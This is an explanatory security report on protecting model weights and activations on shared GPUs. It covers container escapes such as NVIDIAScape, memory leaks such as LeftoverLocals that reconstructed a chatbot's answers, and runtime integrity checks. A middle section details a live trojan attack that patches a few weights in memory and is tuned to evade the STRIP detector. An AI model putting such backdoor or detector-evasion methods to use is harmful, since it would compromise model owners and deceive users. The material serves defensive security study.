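# Protecting AI model weights and activations from malware and side channels on shared hardware

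## Weights and activations on a machine shared with others

A neural network's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed while it serves requests. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Both sit in the memory of a physical machine, usually a server with one or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The company that trained the model often rents this server from a cloud provider. Other customers may run programs on the same hardware, the provider's staff administer it, and malware may infect it. Protecting a running model means preventing these customers, staff and malware from reading or changing its weights and activations.

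Encryption already does much to protect data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (on a network). Data in use, in the memory of a running machine, is harder to protect. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a cloud provider can normally read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, gives the provider this access.

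### The path of a request

Before the first request arrives, the serving software (the program that holds the model and answers users) reads the weights from disk into main memory. Even if the operator encrypts the disk, the weights are in plaintext once they reach main memory, because a processor cannot calculate with encrypted numbers. The software then copies them over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU, into the GPU's own memory, which is HBM in most data-centre accelerators and GDDR in most workstation and consumer cards. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the PCIe transfer as unencrypted by default. The weights cross the link once, at start-up, and stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs.

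A user's prompt reaches the server under ordinary network encryption. The serving software decrypts it in main memory, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and sends them to the GPU over PCIe as plaintext. The GPU turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through the model's layers in order. It reads each layer's weights from its memory, multiplies the vector by them, and writes out a new vector. At every layer it also computes a key and a value for each token, which it stores in the KV cache so that it can process later tokens without recomputing them. The model uses the last vector to score each possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The answer returns to main memory over PCIe, still in plaintext, and the software encrypts it before sending it to the user.

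On an ordinary server, everything between the disk and the network card is plaintext. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the PCIe link but not the contents of GPU memory. If a large model doesn't fit on one GPU, its activations also travel from card to card, or from server to server over a network whose switches, as Jain and colleagues note, may carry other customers' traffic.

### How large each part is

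Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers between layers, and 8 key-value heads, the parallel units that produce keys and values. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of each head in version 3.1 as 128 numbers. Each number takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format.

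- **Weights:** 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB, or roughly 1.75 GB for each layer.
- **Activations passed between layers:** 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes for each token at each layer.
- **KV cache:** 2 (a key and a value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes for each token.

A layer's weights take up about a hundred thousand times as much memory as the vector that passes through it for one token. Inside the layer, the vector briefly widens to 28,672 numbers, or about 57 KB. The GPU can reuse the vector's space almost immediately.

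The GPU writes each token's entry in the KV cache once and reads it at every later step, so the entry has to last until the answer is finished. *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates 327,680 bytes per token for Llama 3.3 70B, which *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) rounds to 0.33 MB. A thousand tokens fill about 328 MB. For a single text of 128,000 tokens, *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates about 42 GB, more than half the 80 GB on an NVIDIA H100. The figure would be 336 GB if each of the model's 64 attention heads kept its own keys and values. A server that holds about 427,000 tokens at once across all its users stores as much cache as weights.

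How much an attacker can learn from a leak depends on these sizes and lifetimes. Suppose an attacker can extract 10,000 bits per second (an invented rate, for scale). Extracting the full weights would take about three and a half years. One token's vector at one layer would take 13 seconds, but the GPU will have overwritten it long before that. Because the weights don't change, an attacker can read them in pieces, reread the parts that came out wrong, and combine the results. But an attacker usually gets only one attempt at reading activations. The KV cache is the exception, and designs such as *KV-LTM*, which keep the cache between sessions as an assistant's long-term memory, would leave it exposed for much longer.

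Weights and activations also matter to different people. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the owners of the model, the data and the computing platform, who may all distrust one another. Stolen weights harm the model owner, because whoever copies them can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training. A leak of activations harms the user, because the model computes them directly from the user's text. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so someone with the weights and the cached keys and values can run candidate tokens through the model and see which one matches. If the weights are public, anyone who obtains the cache can do this.

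### Ways of sharing a GPU

How much hardware a model shares with another customer's program depends on how the provider divides the GPU. By default, Kubernetes, software that many clouds use to assign programs to servers, gives a whole GPU to one container (a packaged program), according to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*. A small model leaves much of that GPU idle, and providers have several ways to let other programs use the rest.

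Under time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. According to Google Cloud, each program keeps its own address space, so a page table translates the addresses it uses into physical ones and gives it no access to another program's memory. Time-slicing does not limit how much of the shared memory a program may take. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says less precisely that there is no memory isolation between the programs, which sounds as though they could read each other's data.

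Programs can also run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, every client has a fully isolated GPU address space. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) says that MPS does not separate address spaces, and calls it unsuitable for unrelated customers for that reason. The advice still holds, because programs under MPS may execute on the same compute unit, they share caches and memory bandwidth, and a fatal error in one reaches every other program on that GPU. By default, MPS admits only one user account at a time, and NVIDIA says that the mode that admits several removes the isolation between them.

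Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its MIG guide, gives the example of a 40 GB A100, which has eight 5 GB memory slices and seven compute slices. An administrator combines these into at most seven instances. Each instance has its own share of the memory, the memory controllers and the L2 cache, and an error in one does not spread to the others. This is the strongest separation of the three, but a provider can time-slice a MIG instance or run MPS inside it, and customers sharing that instance are then no better separated from each other than they would be on an undivided card.

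These kinds of sharing don't suit the 140 GB model, which needs at least two 80 GB cards to itself. Jain and colleagues say that large language models in production typically occupy dedicated servers for this reason. Attacks between programs on one GPU therefore mainly threaten smaller models. Renting whole GPUs keeps other tenants' programs off them, but it doesn't protect the model from the people and software that run the server.

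### Four positions and four aims

An attack on a running model starts from one of four positions. A **co-tenant** is another customer or user whose programs run on the same hardware without administrator rights. **Host malware** controls the operating system or the hypervisor, and a dishonest administrator has the same powers. **Serving malware** runs inside the serving software, for example in a library it loads. A **physical attacker** can touch the machine, or at least bring instruments close to it.

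The attacker may want to read the weights, to read the activations, to infer the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), or to alter the computation so that the model gives wrong answers. On an ordinary server without special protection, the means are these:

| Position | Read weights | Read activations | Infer the architecture | Alter the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | Only through a flaw in the isolation between programs | Only through such a flaw, including memory left uncleared | Timing of shared caches and compute units | Bit flips in shared memory |
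| Host malware | Copy from disk or main memory | Copy prompts, answers and GPU data | Read the model's files | Overwrite weights or code |
| Serving malware | Copy with the server's own permissions | Copy with the server's own permissions | Read the loaded model | Change weights, inputs or answers |
| Physical attacker | Tap on PCIe or a memory module | Tap on PCIe or a memory module | Bus traffic or electromagnetic radiation | Faults through voltage, clock signal or radiation |

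Attacks are easier for the two kinds of malware than for a co-tenant, because the malware uses access that the machine grants it. A co-tenant has to find a fault such as Rowhammer, in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, or use a side channel.

A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation, such as its timing or radiation, that reveals something secret about it. Wang and Oswald distinguish two kinds. Microarchitectural side channels come from parts of the chip that programs share. For example, when the model has just filled a cache, a co-tenant's program runs slightly slower, and the timing of these slowdowns follows the model's layers. These attacks require knowledge of the particular chip. Physical side channels, such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, often require less of this knowledge, but someone has to take the measurement.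 Neither kind of attack breaks an access rule, so information can leak even when the page tables are entirely correct.

Raw memory gives an attacker more than a side channel does, but the attacker still has to work out which bytes belong to which layer. Jain and colleagues tested how hard this is. They copied GPU memory from NVIDIA L40S cards with an existing technique that relies on a modified driver, then joined neighbouring blocks in different orders until the result reproduced a known correct answer. In about eight hours they rebuilt models of up to 11 GB. Standard serving software made the task easier because it places weights in long unbroken stretches. For Llama 3.1 8B, over 91% of the address ranges lay on contiguous physical memory. The test favoured the attacker, who already knew the architecture and had a correct input and output to check against, and 11 GB is far less than 140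 GB. The result still suggests that the lack of labels in GPU memory does little to protect a model.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The main hardware defense against host malware is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that hardware isolates from the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's owner. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing inside a TEE that can be attested.

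In ANSSI's description of the mechanism, the CPU fetches encrypted data from main memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the current workload. It computes on the plaintext inside the chip, where other software cannot reach it, and encrypts the result on the way back to memory. A hypervisor that reads this memory finds ciphertext. Older designs such as Intel's SGX protect a single process. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which can run existing software unmodified.

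A remote customer cannot see whether a server works this way. Attestation provides evidence in the form of a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and what software it has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which sets internet standards, divides the procedure into roles. An attester (here the server) produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party uses the appraisal to decide whether to trust the server. The evidence typically includes the processor model, the firmware version and a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. The processor signs the evidence with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A model owner can then send the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to a server that passes.

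The trusted computing base is everything that has to behave correctly for the protection to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* includes hardware, firmware and software. On an ordinary cloud server, the base includes the hypervisor and the host's operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes both, but the processor, its firmware and all the software the customer runs inside the TEE remain. Malware in the serving software can therefore still reach the model inside a TEE. Attestation catches the malware only if the hardware measured the malicious code and the verifier knows the correct measurement. ANSSI adds that cloud providers often insert their own code into confidential virtual machines, such as the firmware that starts them, so the customer may still have to trust the provider.

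ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of protection against co-tenants and as a way to make attacks from the host harder. It does not consider them secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The hardware vendors' security guarantees exclude physical attacks and any compromise of the manufacturer or its supply chain.

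## Malicious software that runs on the same machine

Malware often needs no side channel. If it has permission to access the serving software's memory, it can copy or overwrite the weights using operating system functions meant for administrators and debugging tools. Its privileges determine how much of the machine it can reach. A typical server has four privilege levels: an ordinary user account, a container, root (the administrator account) on the host, and the hypervisor.

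### What each level can reach

Operating systems decide what a program can access mostly by the account it runs under. Malware that runs under the serving software's account, perhaps because an engineer installed a compromised package, can open the model file, since the serving software has to open it. It may also be able to read the running model's memory. Many Linux systems let a program inspect other programs running under the same account, though some, including Ubuntu, restrict this. The restriction doesn't help if the serving software loads the malware as a library, because the two then run in one process and share all of its memory.

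On Linux, a container gives a program its own file system, its own list of processes and only the GPUs that the operator assigns to it, so malware in one container normally can't open a model in another. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, and privileged software on the host has to set up each container. A flaw in the kernel or in that software can let a program escape its container.

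Root on the host can read and change the memory of every process, including those in containers. It can also replace the GPU driver with a modified version like the one Jain and colleagues used, so moving the weights to the GPU does not protect them from root.

A program with root access in one virtual machine can't read the memory of the others, though the hypervisor can. A program that escapes its container inside a virtual machine serving one customer can therefore reach only that customer's containers. If the containers run directly on a physical server, it can reach those of every customer on the server.

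### The 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A program in a container cannot use a GPU without help, because the GPU driver belongs to the host. When a container starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs small helper programs, called hooks, that make the driver's files and devices available inside it. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in one of these hooks, which runs with root privileges on the host. Wiz nicknamed the flaw (CVE-2025-23266) NVIDIAScape and gave its report, *NVIDIAScape*, the same name.

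The flaw concerned environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. A container image, the package from which a container starts, can define these variables for the software inside it. The privileged hook received them too, and some environment variables determine which code a program loads. A hostile image could therefore make a root program on the host run the attacker's code. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on these variables before the hook starts. The GPU hardware worked correctly, but the separation between the container's contents and the host software that prepares it failed.

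GPU containers were exposed because they depend on this toolkit, and the danger was greatest in managed AI services, where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. The attacker only needed the host to start a malicious image. Wiz proved the escape by having its code write a file on the host as root. Wiz says an attacker could steal or manipulate the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware, though it did not report stealing a model this way. Root access to the host would allow such theft, and Wiz had earlier reached customer data at the providers Replicate and DigitalOcean through similar escapes.

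MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the public catalogue entry with NVIDIA's description, rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* gives the same score but classes the flaw as "Important" rather than "Critical", because the attacker must already be able to run code in a container. That distinction is sensible for a company that runs only its own container images, but it matters little for a cloud provider that runs its customers' images. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, but the estimate does not separate these two cases. As of 18 July 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation in its assessment in the catalogue entry.

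Wiz's researchers had demonstrated the flaw in May at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, where they won $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. All versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7 were vulnerable, although those before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode of operation. *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, by the blogger kidbomb, compares configurations to show that version 1.17.8 gives each hook an explicit list of environment variables, so hooks no longer inherit the container's. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* mention this change only as a new debugging variable for hooks. A follow-up by kidbomb, *CVE-2025-23266*, traces the inheritance to runc, the program that Docker uses by default to start containers. Versions of runc up to 1.2.6 copied the container's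 variables into their own environment before starting the hooks. The developers of runc have since corrected this.

Updating the toolkit fixes this flaw, but there have been others. Wiz disclosed a similar escape in 2024. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes another flaw that could give a crafted image access to the host's file system, and AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* covers a flaw in a different hook that allowed data tampering. In each case, privileged software on the host handled an image that an attacker could write. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and that a provider with several customers on one machine should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization.

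### Changing a few weights in a running model

An attacker with root can alter a model as well as copy it. One such alteration is a trojan, or backdoor, which makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular trigger, and leaves its other answers almost unchanged. Earlier attackers usually changed many weights to plant a trojan, and did it before the victim received the model. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) investigated how small a change could add one to a model that was already running, so that the attack would escape notice.

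They assumed an attacker with root or administrator rights and knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, for example from taking apart another copy of the product. They added triggered examples, labeled falsely, to the training data and computed how strongly each weight affected the error on this mixture. They then retrained only a small group of influential weights. This produced a short list of new values, called a patch, for malware to write over the old ones in memory. They wrote code that applied such patches on Linux and Windows to models in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework.

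The table gives their results, in per cent, for patches of 100 neighbouring weights in every layer.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy on normal inputs, before and after | Attacker's answer on triggered inputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of malicious PDF files | 107,400 | 96.54 → 95.73 | 54.07 → 97.26 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3.3 million | 99.24 → 98.24 | 8.93 → 98.60 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 45.9 million | 95.01 → 92.94 | 9.89 → 96.96 |
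| Steering angle for a car | 2.1 million | 98.05 → 99.98 | 33.16 → 99.93 |

The trigger for the digit model was four bright pixels in a corner of the image, which made the patched model output "5". A larger patch of pixels made the steering model output a right turn whatever the road looked like. Retraining also made the steering model more accurate on normal images, because the original had not been fully trained.

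Smaller patches sometimes worked too. In the CIFAR-10 model, the group changed only 250 weights in each of four layers, about 0.002% of the model, or 4 kilobytes out of 184 megabytes. The trigger then worked on 92.79% of images, and normal accuracy fell to 92.15%. But ten weights per layer were too few for the digit model, where the trigger worked on only 24% of images and normal accuracy fell by 11 points. With only 1% of the training data, patches of 1,000 weights per layer met the group's standard for success on three of the four models and narrowly missed it on the PDF detector.

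Costales and colleagues also tested their trojan against STRIP, then a leading run-time detector. STRIP overlays other images on each input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. A trigger tends to keep the prediction fixed even when the rest of the image changes, so unusually steady predictions suggest a trojan. The group added a penalty during retraining that kept the variation in predictions at its normal level. On the digit model, STRIP could then no longer distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, and the trigger still worked on 95.16% of images, down from 99.97% without the penalty.

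None of this changes the model file. Restarting the service from a clean file would remove the trojan, and the malware would have to write it again.

The four models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't establish how few weights would suffice in a language model with 70 billion weights. Later researchers reduced the number for image classifiers. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which a single flipped bit could put a backdoor into some models. Having to know the weights in advance is also less of an obstacle when a service runs a model whose weights are public.

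### Why encryption and load-time checksums miss both attacks

On a running server, disk and network encryption do not protect weights and prompts from a trojan or a program that has escaped its container. The operating system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them, including any program running as root, and the weights and prompts in memory are already plaintext.

Many operators also hash the model file when they load it and compare the result with a trusted value. Copying the weights doesn't change the hash, so the comparison can't detect theft. It also misses the live trojan, which changes weights only in memory, after the server has checked the file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that the gap is particularly wide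 for models on GPUs. The CPU checks the weights before the GPU uses them, and an attacker with access to GPU memory or to the link between the two processors can alter the weights in the meantime.

### Checking weights while the model runs

Closing the gap requires checking the weights again once they are in place. Wang and colleagues built a simple version of this check for an Intel desktop chip whose CPU and GPU share the same memory. Their program hashes the weights where the GPU will read them, just before the first request, and stops if the hash is wrong. The check took 206 milliseconds for a 24.3 MiB image model. The time grows in proportion to the model's size, so at that speed the 140 GB of Llama 3 70B would take about 19 minutes. A faster processor would shorten this, though Spoczynski and Melara still expect a CPU to need several minutes for 100 GB. Because the check runs only once,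 it doesn't detect changes that malware makes after the service is running.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, do the hashing on the GPU instead. The weights are already there, and a GPU reads its own memory about ten times as fast as a CPU reads main memory. They arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which each piece of the model has its own hash and further hashes combine these, level by level, into one. A server can then recheck a single layer without hashing the rest of the model. They claim that hashing takes under a millisecond per gigabyte. This looks optimistic, since they put GPU memory speed at 1 TB/s or more, and at 1 TB/s just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond. But even at ten milliseconds per gigabyte, a server could check the 140 GB model in 1.4 seconds, so it could run the check often enough to detect a trojan quickly.

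Defenders can also save time by checking less. *FATCAT* (2026), a paper on faults that attackers induce in AI chips, suggests hashing the weights at intervals or when the chip is idle, or hashing only the layers that matter most for safety, such as those behind a model's refusals. Checking selected layers works only if the attacker can't achieve the same result by changing other layers. Costales and colleagues found that, in the steering model, patching 1,000 weights in any one of several layers was enough.

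*SILK* (2026) goes furthest by checking data as it streams from memory, including activations and the KV cache, which have no fixed correct value to compare against. It uses message authentication codes, which are tags that depend on a secret key, so someone who alters a block of data without the key can't produce a matching tag. Smaller blocks require moving more tags through memory, but with larger blocks the chip must wait for more data before it can verify any of it. If the chip starts computing early, it has to hold back the results until the check is complete. *SILK* saves space by embedding check bits in the least significant bits of the numbers.

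On an ordinary server, malware with root can defeat software checks of the weights by changing the checking program or the hash it compares against. Costales and colleagues considered a simpler defence, making the weights' memory read-only, but found that the server has to write the weights at some point and that malware inside the process can make the memory writable again. Checking the weights also doesn't protect the code that multiplies them, which an attacker can alter instead, including through Rowhammer.

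### What a TEE changes

Running the check in a TEE puts it out of reach of host malware. In Spoczynski and Melara's design, an Intel TDX virtual machine protects the check even if the hypervisor, the host's operating system and neighbouring virtual machines are hostile. The design still assumes that the GPU's compute units and the connection to them are trustworthy. When it was published in October 2025, the hashing worked on existing GPUs, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking had to wait for TDX Connect, an Intel extension that brings devices such as GPUs inside the protected boundary.

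Suppose a model runs in a confidential virtual machine, with a GPU that also blocks access from the host, and malicious code escapes from a container elsewhere on the same server. The attacker gains root on the host but can read the virtual machine's memory only as ciphertext. The attacker therefore can't copy the weights from it or write a working trojan into it, but can still shut the virtual machine down.

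If the provider runs several customers' containers inside one confidential virtual machine, however, an attacker who escapes from a container gets root inside the TEE, and both attacks work as they would on an unprotected server. A malicious library in the serving software can carry out the attacks without an escape.

Attestation has the same gap as the load-time checksum, because the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the measured software. In early 2025, a verifier would have had no reason to reject a vulnerable version of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, because the software was genuine and nobody had yet reported the flaw. The virtual machine's operator still has to keep hostile code out by ordinary means, starting with prompt updates and a separate virtual machine for each customer.

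## LeftoverLocals: activations left in GPU memory

In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits and the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that GPUs from several vendors failed to keep programs' data separate. When these GPUs switched from one program to another, they did not clear a small part of their memory, so a co-tenant's program could read what the previous program had left there. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) used this flaw (CVE-2023-4969) to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user while the model was producing them.

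### Why data stays in local memory

A GPU consists of many compute units, each with its own processors and local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. Only threads in the same group, which run on the same compute unit, share its contents. Local memory is much faster to read than global memory, the card's GDDR or HBM, but it typically holds only 16 to 64 KB per compute unit. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large consumer card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB each, or about 5.5 MB in all.

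The hardware fills an ordinary cache automatically, but a program has to put data in local memory itself. Programmers use local memory for numbers the program will need many times.

A GPU runs a model as a sequence of short routines, such as matrix multiplications. These are called kernels, but they are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. When two programs share the GPU, it usually finishes one routine before starting the next, which may belong to the other program. Each routine receives some local memory when it starts and gives it up when it ends. The memory keeps its last values until something overwrites them, so a routine that reads its local memory before writing to it may find the previous routine's data. Separate address spaces don't prevent this, because the two programs use the same physical local memory in turn.

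*Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that an operating system may not clear main memory as soon as a program frees it, but guarantees that the memory is zeroed before another program uses it. GPUs managed their own memory without this guarantee.

### What a language model leaves behind

Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, and fetching it from global memory every time would be slow. Fast software libraries therefore cut the matrices into tiles, copy a tile of weights and a tile of activations into local memory, multiply them there, and move on to the next pair. When the routine ends, the last tiles are still in local memory. In Sorensen and Khlaaf's experiment, these amounted to about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of activations per layer. Many layers have matrices of hundreds of megabytes, so the leftover tiles are only fragments of them.

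The output layer leaves behind more useful data, the single vector of activations that it multiplies by a large matrix of weights to score the possible next tokens. In the model that Sorensen and Khlaaf used, the matrix took up about 128 MB but the vector only about 4 KB. The multiplication uses the vector repeatedly, so a fast routine keeps all of it in local memory. Anyone who has both the vector and the matrix can repeat the multiplication and find out which token the model was about to produce.

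### The experiment

The attacker was a co-tenant who could run their own programs on the GPU, which usually requires no special privileges. They had to run these programs while the victim was using the model.

Sorensen and Khlaaf first tested for the flaw with two programs. A writer filled local memory with a known value, and a listener read local memory without writing to it first. If the listener found the known value, the GPU was vulnerable. On the RX 7900 XT, the listener could collect the card's entire local memory, about 5.5 MB, each time it ran.

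Sorensen and Khlaaf then replaced the writer with a language model. The victim chatted with WizardLM-7B, a public model with 7 billion weights, through llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. The model has about 33 layers, and 33 readings of 5.5 MB add up to about 181 MB, the amount they report for each query.

To reconstruct the answer, the attacker first used the leaked fragments of weights to identify the model, and could then download its complete weights from the internet. The listener then looked for the vector that enters the output layer. It could recognise this vector by its size and the zeros on either side, a pattern that identified the right layer nearly every time. The attacker multiplied each captured vector by the downloaded weights and printed the resulting token.

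The reconstructed text had several kinds of errors:

- **Repeated tokens:** the listener sometimes ran twice before the model had computed its next token.
- **Missing tokens:** the listener sometimes did not run immediately after the output layer.
- **Junk tokens:** the attacker sometimes mistook other data for the vector.
- **Related words:** a slightly damaged vector could produce a word of similar meaning. In the published example, "Facebook" appeared wrongly in a text with names such as Google and Amazon.

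Random sampling could cause more errors of the last kind, because chat software often picks at random among the highest-scoring tokens, and the attacker recovers the scores but not which token the software picked.

Sorensen and Khlaaf say the stolen text was more than enough to understand the response, but they give no error rate. They had also modified the victim's software. The llama.cpp routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector kept partial results in local memory, not the vector itself, so they replaced it with one that stored the vector there, following standard advice for fast GPU code. They say a more complicated calculation would have worked on the original routine. The experiment therefore proves that the GPU leaked and that a common way of writing this routine exposes the answers, but it doesn't show how accurate the attack would have been against unmodified llama.cpp.

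### Outputs were recovered, weights were not

The listener collected around 80 MB of weights in one pass through the model. This was less than 2% of WizardLM-7B, which takes up more than 4 GB even in the experiment's compressed five-bit format. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the fragments only to identify a public model, a step they assumed would be straightforward.

An attacker could in principle gather more of the weights over many queries, although the listener gets only the tiles left when a routine ends, and these may be much the same every time. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not try to collect a whole model this way. They argue that local memory holds weights as well as inputs and outputs, and that a more inventive attacker could do greater damage.

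A private model would have been harder to listen to, because the attacker could capture the vector but would not have the matrix that turns it into a token. The attack as demonstrated therefore threatens the users of public models but takes little from the models' owners. Those users would be unlikely to notice the attack, because GPUs don't log reads of uncleared memory and the listener barely slows the machine down.

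### Which GPUs leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested devices from seven vendors. In September 2023, they reported the flaw to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. The vendors had 125 days to respond before publication on 16 January 2024.

| Vendor | Result of the tests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two Radeon cards and a Ryzen processor with built-in graphics | Optional clearing mode, from May 2024 |
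| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, a third-generation iPad Air and a MacBook Air M2 | Fixes in the A17 and M3 processors; in January 2024 the iPad appeared to be patched, but the MacBook still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak on two phones | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the phone tested, but Google found it on other devices | Driver fix in December 2023 |
| Arm | Non-zero values on three devices, which Arm attributed to the listener's own process | Said its GPUs were unaffected |
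| NVIDIA | No leak on a GeForce RTX 4070 | Said its GPUs were unaffected |
| Intel | No leak | No reply to the researchers |

According to Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Google planned to include mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs in ChromeOS on the day of publication. Microsoft told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case.

The tests covered phones, personal computers and consumer graphics cards, but no data-centre accelerators. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak between users and between Docker containers on Linux machines. They thought large cloud providers were probably not exposed, because such providers rarely share a GPU between customers and would partition it between virtual machines if they did. They had no conclusive evidence for this.

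AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, covers its Instinct accelerators for data centres. For two of them, the MI210 and the MI300X, it lists one fix for programs inside the same virtual machine and another for separate virtual machines. This suggests that running customers in separate virtual machines was not enough to prevent the leak on these cards.

### Earlier and later leaks of the same kind

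Researchers had found uncleared memory on NVIDIA GPUs a decade earlier. In an experiment described in *CUDA Leaks* (2013), one program recovered everything another had left in global memory, provided it reserved exactly as much memory as the other had released. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes similar leaks from shared memory and from registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on. The proposed defence for global and shared memory was to overwrite them with zeros. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this research is why NVIDIA's GPUs passed their test. They added evidence that other vendors' GPUs still had the problem and that it could expose a conversation with a language model.

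Global memory would be a more valuable target than local memory because it holds all the weights and the KV cache. Sorensen and several colleagues, as well as Fabian Rauscher and Daniel Gruss, also reported a global memory leak in AMD's Linux drivers. According to AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, first published in February 2025, a program could read values that another had left in global memory (CVE-2024-36353). AMD fixed the drivers starting with Linux kernel 6.10. It lists its Instinct accelerators as unaffected and does not believe that products using ROCm, its software for general computing on GPUs, were affected either.

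Similar leaks are still being found. In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that its GPU firmware did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines (CVE-2026-0427). The flaw affected the MI210, MI300X and MI325X accelerators, among others. An attacker needed administrator rights inside a virtual machine, and AMD rated the severity 4.6 out of 10. AMD had found the flaw itself and released fixes in June 2025.

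### Clearing memory as a defence

To stop the listener, the GPU has to clear local memory every time it switches to another program, before that program can run. Clearing it only when a program exits would not have been enough, because the listener read the data while the chat was still running. Mesa, a set of open-source graphics drivers, did clear local memory on AMD GPUs after each computation, but it used a separate routine, so the GPU could run a listener between the computation and the clearing. An RX 7900 XT with Mesa drivers was among the systems that leaked.

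Developers can also clear local memory at the end of their own GPU routines, so that no other program can run before the memory is cleared. This is difficult in practice because the code that uses local memory is often deep inside a library for fast arithmetic. A compiler may also delete the added instructions, since nothing later in the routine uses the zeros. Trail of Bits therefore argues for a fix at a lower level, such as the driver.

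The Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation* describes AMD's fix, a new operating mode. The driver lets only one process at a time use the GPU's main processing engine, for graphics as well as computing. Between processes, a small program called a cleaner shader clears local memory and registers. It finishes before the GPU starts any new task, so a listener can't run before the data is cleared, as it could with Mesa. On GPUs that support partitions, an administrator can turn the mode on for each partition separately.

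The mode is off by default. AMD warns that it will reduce performance when several processes would otherwise run at once, by an amount that depends on how many there are. Clearing the registers causes a smaller slowdown. AMD's bulletin gives no figures. The warning implies that performance would fall most for a provider that packs many small models onto one GPU, which is also where co-tenants are most likely to be strangers. A provider that gives each GPU to a single program would lose little performance, but it has no co-tenants to guard against. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* quotes a claim from the driver patches that the cleaner shader improves performance, which is hard to reconcile with AMD's warning.

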